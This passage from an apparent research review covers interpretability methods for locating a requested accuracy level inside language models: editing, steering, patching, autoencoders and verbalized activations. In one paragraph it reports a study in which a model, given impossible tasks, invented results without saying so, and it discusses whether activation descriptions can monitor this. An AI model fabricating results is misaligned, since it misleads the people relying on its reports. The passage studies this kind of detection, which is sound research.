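Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in a later reply, *Mechanistic Unlearning*, that the result depends on how researchers choose the location. Causal tracing looks for components that affect the output, whereas Guo and colleagues looked for the MLPs that look up a fact and add it to the activations, before later components turn it into an answer. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they chose the layers where a probe for the sport improved fastest. They trained Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to give a false sport for 16 or 64 athletes,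 each time updating only the lookup MLPs, components chosen by causal tracing, or components chosen at random. The number of trainable parameters was the same for all three selections.

The difference appeared when Guo and colleagues asked about the athletes in a multiple-choice format that the training had not used. Only the edits to the lookup MLPs carried over to any meaningful degree, beating the other selections by more than 40%. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the correct sports for half of the athletes and tested them on the other half. This brought back as much as 63% of the original answers after edits chosen by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup MLPs. However, most selections did about equally well when the task was to change every player of one sport to golf.

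The two papers are compatible. Hase and colleagues mainly measured whether an edit changed the answer to the original prompt, and edits at many locations can do that. Location mattered more when Guo and colleagues tested whether the change survived a new format. A search for accuracy control should therefore test any trained component on reworded requests too.

However, the best place to edit a model to remove a fact may be a poor place to control accuracy. A model that follows c must keep the facts it withholds, because a less strict request may call for them. Useful changes would therefore more likely affect how the model turns retrieved information into text. If a trained model can no longer give an omitted date when asked for it directly, training may have damaged its knowledge instead of teaching it to follow c.

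### From steering vectors to weight edits

Wang and Veitch's rank-1 edits show that a small change to the weights can have the same effect as steering. In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) use this connection to choose which components to edit. They compute a steering vector v for each layer's attention and MLP outputs by subtracting the average output during false answers from the average during truthful ones. They then give each component (one attention head or one MLP neuron) a score g, which is the cosine between v and the component's average output. The score is positive if the component usually pushes towards truthful answers and negative if it usually pushes away from them.

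The strength of the edit is

λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρα, 0) ÷ (ρ(1 − α))

where ρ limits the total amount of editing and α controls how many components the method leaves alone. With ρ = .4 and α = .8, any component with a score between −.32 and .32 stays unchanged. A head with g = .5 gets λ = 2.25, and one with g = −.5 gets λ = −2.25.

If W is the component's output matrix and u is v scaled to length one, the edit multiplies the part of the component's output along v by

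1 + λ ÷ ‖Wᵀu‖

A positive λ amplifies what the head already writes in that direction, while a negative λ shrinks it, or reverses it if the edit is large enough. Suppressing a head that promotes false answers can therefore make the model more truthful without adding anything new.

On TruthfulQA, the edits raised the share of questions on which Llama-3-8B-Instruct preferred the true answer from 40.3% to 53.1%. They lowered the model's average accuracy on three unrelated benchmarks from 65.8% to 62.7%. When Sun and colleagues edited only attention heads or only MLP neurons, editing heads improved truthfulness more in both models they tested. In Gemma-2-2B, most of the edits suppressed heads.

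The opposite was true in experiments on the length of written reasoning, which depended mainly on small edits to many MLP neurons. If truthfulness and length depend on different components, a model could control them separately, as the separate-quantities view predicts. But the length experiments used different models and tested them mostly on mathematics, science and coding problems, so the contrast may come from the models or the tasks.

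The truthfulness measure also has a serious weakness, which is that a model can score well on it even after losing other abilities. When one variation of the method spread edits over all the components instead of a few, Llama's accuracy on all three unrelated benchmarks fell to zero, but it still preferred the true answer on 57.95% of the questions, more than the model with the successful edits. In Gemma, spreading the edits worked slightly better than concentrating them, on both truthfulness and the other benchmarks, so the evidence that truthfulness depends on only a few heads is mixed.

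Like the comparisons in the previous section, these experiments show where one kind of edit works. Sun and colleagues calculate their edits without training the model, so we cannot tell from them which components would change if the model learned to follow c. The edits also push the model towards truthful answers in every conversation, whereas an accuracy constraint should have a different effect at each requested level of accuracy.

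### Splitting the weights into parts

All these methods treat a head, a neuron or a matrix as the natural unit, but training may spread one mechanism across many of them. Parameter decomposition, which researchers introduced in 2025, tries to avoid this assumption by writing the whole list of weights as a sum:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_k

Each part is as long as θ and can include weights from several layers. An optimization procedure searches for individually simple parts, only a few of which the model needs for any given text.

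A researcher could search a model trained to follow c for parts that the model needs only when a prompt states an accuracy level. Finding such parts would be the most direct answer to the question about parameters, but it wouldn't show what each part does. A part that matters for accuracy requests might only process percentages. Different decompositions might also describe the same weights about equally well. The first tests used toy networks, far simpler than a model that writes biographies.

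### What fine-tuning leaves in place

Whether training builds on existing signals depends partly on whether it preserves them. In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared attention heads in language models with the same heads in versions later trained to handle images. They gave each model some context, a question and an answer that was either true or hallucinated, and trained a probe on each head's output at the end of the answer. The probe's accuracy on held-out examples was the head's truth score.

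The scores of related models correlated at about .77 to .98. When Choi and colleagues used different datasets for the original and the descendant, the correlation between Vicuna-7B and its descendants was still .51 to .64, compared with .04 to .08 between Vicuna and the unrelated Mistral-7B. Fine-tuning also changed the attention weights very little.

The comparison with Mistral is weaker evidence than it seems, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. There is no reason to expect the fifth head in one model to match the fifth head in a model trained separately. Choi and colleagues also suggest that truthful heads survive because they are in the later layers, where the weights changed least. Their evidence is that 80% of the top 20 heads in one descendant were in layers 10 to 31. But those layers are 22 of the model's 32, so about 69% of the top heads would be there by chance.

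The high correlations within families are still good evidence that fine-tuning can leave the information in individual heads largely intact. But these correlations concern whether an answer agrees with a supplied text or image, and a biography written from memory has no such source. The heads that detect a conflict with the context may not help judge whether a remembered date is right.

### An existing signal or a new filter

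Training for a requested level could work in two ways. On the reuse hypothesis, the model already has a confidence signal, and training connects it to the number in the prompt. On the new-filter hypothesis, training builds a new way of selecting facts. For instance, the model might leave out dates and prizes when c is high, even when its confidence in a particular date is high.

| Test | Reuse of a confidence signal | New filter |
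|---|---|---|
| Which weight changes matter | Those that carry c to each new fact and compare it with confidence | Also those that compute the features the filter uses |
| Freezing the layers that compute confidence during training | The model still learns to follow c | Learning suffers if the filter has to form in those layers |
| Removing the original confidence signal after training | The model stops choosing facts according to c | The model can still follow c |
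| Which facts disappear as c rises | Those the original model doubted, whatever their type | Types of fact that were often wrong in the training data |

Both hypotheses require the model to carry c to the places where it chooses facts, so large changes in attention weights, like those Ye and colleagues found, would not show which is correct. A small total change would not either, because a simple filter may need few new weights.

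Gong and colleagues' method of making their training data somewhat favors reuse. They chose which facts to delete using confidence scores, which were the probabilities that Mistral, before this training, gave to "True" when asked whether each fact was true or false. The information behind the order of deletion was therefore already available from the original model. But Mistral gave these judgments after reading a complete statement, so it would need an earlier signal to make the same choices while writing.

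The confidence cut-off for deleting facts also varied between biographies in the training data. Gong and colleagues deleted facts only until the remaining ones met the accuracy target when checked against Wikipedia. If 92% of the facts in a famous person's biography were already correct, a target of .9 left the text unchanged, including any doubtful facts. In a less accurate biography, the same target could remove facts with much higher confidence. To reproduce this, the model has to judge how accurate it tends to be about the person, and general familiarity with that person might be enough to do so.

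The training was also short. With 3,302 examples in batches of 256, one pass through the data takes about 13 updates, so the limit of 30 passes allows fewer than 400. This fits better with connecting existing signals than with building an elaborate filter. So few updates could still produce a crude rule about dates and prizes, because the original model can presumably already tell a date from a profession.

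The results of He and colleagues also give some support to reuse. Their model responded to accuracy targets in mathematics but kept answering SimpleQA questions that it nearly always got wrong. If training readily built new filters, the model should have learned to decline most of those questions. Training seems to have worked mainly where the model already had a useful signal of its own errors.

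For biographies, a third possibility is that training connected c to an existing setting for length. The important weight changes would then be small and lie in the connections, much as the reuse hypothesis predicts, but the model's confidence signal would remain after training and go unused. Finding those connections would therefore not be enough to confirm the reuse hypothesis unless the researcher also held length fixed.

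## An experiment that could locate the constraints

The protocol proposed here for finding a requested accuracy level inside a model combines methods that researchers have published for simpler tasks. Its central step is to copy activations from a run with a strict accuracy requirement into a run with a lenient one, and record which claims disappear from the biography. If low-confidence claims disappear and high-confidence ones remain, the copied activations affected accuracy. If claims disappear regardless of the model's confidence in them, the activations probably affected only length.

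### A model that follows the request

The search should start with a model whose answers demonstrably change with the requested level, c. If the answers don't change with c, failing to find c inside the model is uninformative.

The Mistral-7B model that Gong and colleagues trained is the natural candidate, but its training examples make it hard to isolate c. Stricter requests tended to come with shorter answers. When 60% of the facts in a first draft were correct, that draft became the answer for every level from .1 to .6, so these examples didn't train the model to treat those levels differently. Finally, the prompt ("Output information that you deem 80% confident") sets a minimum confidence for each claim, whereas the example answers only needed the required share of their claims to be correct.

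A new round of training could avoid these problems. The researcher would sample many unconstrained biographies of each person, pool the facts in them, and score each fact by the original model's probability for "True", as Gong and colleagues did. They would then calibrate the scores on facts they can check, so that about 80% of the facts scored .8 are correct. Each training prompt would ask for up to N facts and set a minimum confidence c for each fact. The answer would list up to N facts, drawn at random from those that meet this minimum, in random order and one per line.

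In the earlier example of ten facts, all ten pass a lenient threshold of .3 and five pass a strict threshold of .8. If the prompt asks for up to ten facts, the strict threshold gives a shorter answer. If it asks for up to five, both thresholds give five facts, but the expected accuracy is .716 at the lenient threshold and .932 at the strict one, so accuracy can change while the number of facts stays fixed. The random order matters because a model that always wrote the facts it was most sure of first could raise its accuracy by stopping sooner.

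Before examining any activations, the researcher should test the model on new people. With N fixed at five, the average confidence of the stated facts should rise with c. If it doesn't, there is no point in continuing. The researcher should also run every later test on Mistral as it was before this training, because the unused-ingredients view makes predictions about both versions.

The result would show how one model can represent such a constraint. Other models, trained on ordinary instructions, might represent it differently or not at all.

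### Prompts and probes

Seven thresholds from .3 to .9 and three limits on the number of facts (3, 5 and 10) give 21 combinations. Each combination needs several wordings. For example, a threshold of .9 could be written as "at least 90% sure" or "no more than a one-in-ten chance of being wrong". Some prompts should contain the same number for an irrelevant reason, such as the reader being 90 years old.

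The experiment would train the probes on thresholds of .3, .5, .7 and .9, then test them on thresholds of .4, .6 and .8 using new wordings and new people. Control tasks can then show how much a probe could have memorized.

The most important places to probe are the last token of the prompt and the line break before each claim. At the line breaks, the researcher should fit separate probes for c, N, the model's confidence in the next claim, and the margin between that confidence and c. The model may represent only this margin. Each comparison should hold the line number and N fixed, so that a probe cannot predict c from how far the answer has progressed.

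Half the prompts should put the accuracy request before the person's name, and half should put it after. If the request comes first, the activation at the end of it cannot contain anything about that person, because a transformer language model computes each activation from only the current and earlier tokens. If the request comes last, the activation there may already contain a plan for the biography.

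### Activation patching step by step

*PatchLens* (2026) illustrates activation patching with two landmarks. Copying the right activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" shifts the model's answer from "Rome" towards "Paris".

What the experiment traces depends on how the two prompts differ. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would locate the language of the text, while patching from "The Louvre is in" would locate the landmark. For an accuracy request, the two prompts should therefore name the same person, set the same N, have the same number of tokens and differ only in the threshold. The procedure is then as follows:

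1. Run the strict prompt (c = .8) and save its activations.
2. Run the lenient prompt (c = .3), replacing the activation at one layer and position with the saved one.
3. Sample 50 answers from the patched run, and 50 each from the unpatched strict and lenient runs.
4. Count how often each fact in the pool appears in each set, then repeat for other layers and positions.

For each fact, the researcher can compute

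transfer = (lenient − patched) ÷ (lenient − strict)

where each term is the share of answers that include the fact. If a marriage date appears in 80% of lenient answers, 10% of strict ones and 45% of patched ones, the transfer is .5. Facts that are about equally common in strict and lenient answers have to be left out of this measure, since the denominator is close to zero.

Patching in the middle of an answer needs more care, because the strict and lenient runs will usually contain different facts by then. The researcher can give both runs the same first three facts and patch at the line break before the fourth. To check for bugs, the researcher can replace the activations at every position in one layer with those from the strict run. The next-token probabilities must then match the strict run exactly, because the later layers receive no other input. If they don't match, there is a bug.

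Copying activations from strict to lenient runs shows which ones are enough to impose strictness, while copying from lenient to strict shows which ones the model needs to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions can give very different results, just as transplanting and restoring weights can. If the model drops a claim only when two heads both carry the strict request, patching one head at a time reveals them only when copying from lenient to strict. If either head is enough to make the model drop the claim, patching one at a time reveals them only when copying from strict to lenient. A search in only one direction can therefore miss some components.

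Other components can also compensate for a patch, so patching an important component may have only a small effect. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that become active when the usual ones fail, and cite a case in which these heads made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

A large effect can also mislead. In their toy example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the next position, and a neuron combines it with "Peace". Restoring the neuron's output restores the answer even without the head, although the model normally needs both. Similarly, a patch in a late layer just before a claim might carry the decision to write a birthplace next, but not the threshold behind it.

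### Swapping the threshold between people

To separate the threshold from such decisions, we could take the strict activation from a biography of someone else. Heimersheim and Nanda treat "interchange intervention" as another name for patching, but the term often implies a test of an explicit hypothesis about what the model computes. Here the hypothesis is that the model states a fact only if its confidence is at least c.

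Suppose a researcher copies the activation at the end of a strict request about Marie Curie into a lenient request about the person in the ten-fact example. If the activation holds the strict threshold of .8, the model should now omit the facts at .70, .60, .50, .40 and .30. If the strict threshold were .9, the model should also omit the fact at .85. An activation that held a plan for Curie's biography should not produce this pattern. Prompts that put the request before the name give the clearest test, because the activation cannot contain such a plan before the name appears.

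A whole activation can carry the threshold along with other things, so researchers often replace only part of it. Distributed alignment search trains a direction d, of length one, so that swapping the part of the activation along d produces the intended answer:

h_new = h_lenient + [d · (h_strict − h_lenient)] d

Training the direction makes this method powerful but less trustworthy. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compared patches along trained directions with whole-activation patches at 18,221 places in six small models. At 16,489 of them, patching the direction changed the output significantly more than patching the whole activation did. In a movie review, for example, replacing the whole activation at one verb produced 9% of the effect of swapping the entire input, but replacing only the part along a trained direction produced 86%.

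Part of an activation can have a larger effect than the whole activation because the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add. If one direction shifts the log-odds by 3 and the whole activation shifts them by only 1, the rest of the activation must shift them by about −2. Training that rewards a larger effect will find the direction and leave out the part that opposes it. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the whole activation's effect, most of the excess disappeared.

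They recommend reporting both effects. If the whole activation has no effect, even in combination with another part of the input, the success of a trained direction is not evidence that the model uses that location. This advice is good for a search for c, although their tasks compared two possible next tokens and writing a biography involves many more choices.

Comparing sizes does not catch every false result. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives an example, a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units are (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so an input of 1 gives 1 and an input of 3 gives 3. If a researcher swaps only the part along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 from the second run into the first, the units change from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1). The output becomes 3, the same as if the researcher had replaced all three units.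 But the change in output comes from the second unit, which is zero for every input unless a researcher intervenes.

The paper's remedy is to remove the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, then patch again. In this network, only the second unit remains, and it is zero in both runs, so the patch no longer has an effect.

Large models are harder to check. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) reports that an earlier paper, *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), showed that common interventions routinely produce activations unlike natural ones, which is only sometimes harmless. To distinguish the harmless cases from the others, Liu and Chen added artificial pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt without an intervention, and switching them off showed which interventions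 had depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", Liu and Chen trained directions with the pathways in place. When the pathways drove individual neurons outside their usual ranges, 81–100% of these directions' successes relied mainly on the pathways.

The distance from a patched activation to its nearest natural neighbours was worse than chance at identifying these false successes on this task, with an AUROC of .21 to .46. A test of the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen limited each later neuron to its range in natural runs that give the same answer, then measured how much of the effect disappeared. This identified the false successes with an AUROC of .82 to 1.00 when the pathway drove individual neurons outside those ranges. When only the combination of values was unusual, the AUROC fell to between .39 and .70 in the three larger models.

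The problem may be uncommon without added pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their usual ranges. But the figure was about 30% on a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B, when the researchers deliberately kept the trained direction away from the part of the activation that normally carries the answer. For accuracy requests, a researcher could limit the later neurons to their ranges in strict biographies written without intervention, then check whether the doubtful claims still disappear. That result would be reassuring, but the neurons could still have an unusual combination of values within those ranges.

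### Which claims disappear

The main test compares the facts a patch removes with those it leaves. Suppose the lenient answer contains all ten facts from the example, and a patch reduces it to five. A patch that imposes a stricter threshold keeps the five most certain facts, for an expected accuracy of .932, while a patch that only shortens the answer keeps five at random, for an average of .716. Random removal would leave exactly the five most certain facts in one of every 252 biographies on average. If every person resembled the one in the example, then with twenty biographies under each kind of patch, the two averages would differ by more than four standard errors.

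Real answers will be less tidy, so the researcher should model the chance that each fact from the lenient answer survives:

log-odds(kept) = β₀ + β₁ · patched + β₂ · confidence + β₃ · patched × confidence

"Patched" is 1 in the patched run and 0 otherwise. A brevity setting makes every fact less likely to survive, so β₁ is negative and β₃ is about zero. An accuracy constraint affects doubtful facts more than certain ones, so β₃ is positive. The regression also needs terms for the fact's position, its type and the person. Without a term for type, a patch that removed all dates and prizes could appear to select facts by confidence, since dates and prizes are often doubtful. The fairest comparison is between facts of the same type about the same person, such as a birth date at .95 and a marriage date at .50.

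The comparison patch comes from a run with the same c but a smaller N, and it should remove facts without regard to confidence. With N fixed at five, the accuracy patch should replace doubtful facts with surer ones while keeping the answer at five lines, which a brevity setting could not do. If one patch changes which facts appear and the other changes only how many, the model has at least partly separate controls for accuracy and detail.

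The result depends on the measure of confidence. If the "True" scores differ from the signal the model uses while writing, β₃ will be too small, so the researcher should also test whether the removed facts are more often wrong. A judge should separately record facts that the model states less precisely instead of omitting.

The researcher should then compare each trained edit with equally well-trained edits at random heads, since Wang and Veitch found that those can work just as well. In the last stage, the researcher restores the original weights one component at a time. Mistral-7B has 32 layers, each with an attention block and an MLP, so there are 64 single restorations. The 2,016 pairs are also worth testing, in case two components do the same job. After each restoration, the researcher should measure β₃ as well as average accuracy, and check for general damage to the model's writing.

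### Sparse autoencoders and split steering vectors

Patching tests a location that the researcher has already chosen. A sparse autoencoder can suggest candidates without being told what to look for. It converts an activation x into feature strengths f, and these into a reconstruction x̂:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here σ sets most of the strengths to zero, and each column of W_dec is a candidate direction. A researcher could look for features whose strength rises with c in every wording, then swap only those features between strict and lenient runs.

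In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) first tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known features. Three of the four designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features. On real activations, autoencoders with partly random features did about as well as fully trained ones, scoring .87 against .90 for interpretability, .69 against .72 for probing, and .73 against .72 for editing the model's behaviour. A feature that looks like "strictness" is therefore weak evidence that the model represents strictness, unless it clearly outperforms the best feature from a random baseline.

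Hiramatsu and colleagues use the same tool more narrowly, to split steering vectors. They pair each activation with its nearest neighbour from a contrasting set of texts and use an autoencoder to rebuild the differences. The autoencoder has only 16 features, about four of which are active at a time. Its decoder has no constant term, so every rebuilt difference is a sum of the 16 directions with non-negative weights. The researchers then steer the model along each direction and have another model describe what changed.

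They measured consistency by the similarity of these descriptions across prompts. In seven of eight settings, ordinary steering vectors scored .14 to .24, while the separated directions averaged .29 to .55. In the eighth, the ordinary vector scored .504 and the separated directions averaged .438. The scores cover only directions that passed a filter for relevance and clear effects, and applying the same filter to randomly chosen differences accounted for part of the gain.

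Some of the directions in Llama-3.1-8B seem relevant to informativeness. Two were described as "Answer omits the requested details" and "Broad, generic overview that avoids precise requested details". But they came from a contrast between safe and unsafe answers, where leaving out details can be a way to decline a request, so they may have little to do with ordinary vagueness.

The pairs for accuracy requests already exist because each strict prompt has a lenient version. The researcher could split the differences between the paired prompts into 16 directions and run the selective-removal test on each. One direction might remove doubtful facts, and another might shorten every answer. The original difference combines both, so it would look like a single accuracy vector with a side effect on length.

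### Descriptions of activations in words

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduces a more ambitious tool from Anthropic, which consists of two language models. The verbalizer describes an activation in English, and the reconstructor reconstructs the activation from the description alone. The two models are trained together to make the reconstruction accurate. Given the activation at the line break before a claim, the verbalizer might produce a description such as "the writer should include only well-established facts".

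The descriptions can contain information that a model does not report when asked. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to infer facts such as the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every phrasing of the questions, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. They also gave the model tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the runs in which it invented a result without saying so. The descriptions sometimes revealed the invention, with false alarms in only about 1% of honest runs. But the descriptions came from activations on the invented text itself, so this does not show that a warning exists before the model commits to a claim.

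Their results were weaker for questions about what the model would have done under different conditions. In one test, which was to tell whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, performance did not improve after the first fifth of training. Whether a fact would disappear at a stricter threshold is the same kind of question.

The descriptions also contain false statements. Chen (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that training with the standard method made the descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also added unsupported details. When Bazzani and Mossing penalized false claims throughout training, the descriptions became vaguer, the same trade-off between accuracy and detail that occurs when a model is asked for an accurate biography. A short period of supervision at the end of training reduced false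 claims with much less loss of detail.

Errors in a single detail are the hardest to detect, and they matter most here. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used the reconstructor to judge between true and false descriptions. The true description ranked above descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative differed by one false claim, the true description ranked higher only 60.2% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance given 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points. "Only facts that are 90% certain" and "only facts that are 70% certain" also differ in one detail, so a description may show that the prompt asks for accuracy without reliably giving the level.

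A researcher can test whether the descriptions add information about c by having two judges guess the threshold, one from the descriptions at the line breaks and the other from the facts written so far. If the first judge does no better than the second, the descriptions add nothing. Even if the first judge does better, the descriptions would only suggest where to patch.

### What the possible results would mean

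Several outcomes would leave the choice between the three views open, including some that would look like successes.

| Result | View it favours | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Probes for c transfer to new levels and wordings. One patch removes doubtful facts at fixed N, and a different one changes only the number of facts. | Separate quantities | The patched place may be one of several that carry c. |
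| Confidence and c are about as readable before training as after it. The same patch does nothing before training and removes doubtful facts afterwards. Restoring later components ends the control. | Unused ingredients | Training may have strengthened the signals in ways the probes missed. |
| Single patches and restorations do little, but several together do more than the sum of their effects. | Many parts | Backup components for a single mechanism could produce the same pattern. |
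| A patch for c removes facts regardless of confidence. | None | The model may have linked c to a setting for length. |
| A patch removes dates and prizes, whether the model is sure of them or not. | None | The model may have learned a crude filter by type of fact. |
| Probes recover c, but no patch changes which facts appear. | None | The model may not use c there, or the patches may have missed a necessary combination. |
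| A trained direction removes doubtful facts, but the whole activation from a strict run does not. | None | The edit may work through a pathway that the model does not normally use. |
| Trained edits work equally well at chosen and random heads. | None | The edits give control over accuracy but no evidence of where the model holds c. |
| At fixed N, the average confidence of the stated facts does not rise with c. | None | The model does not follow the request, so the search should not begin. |
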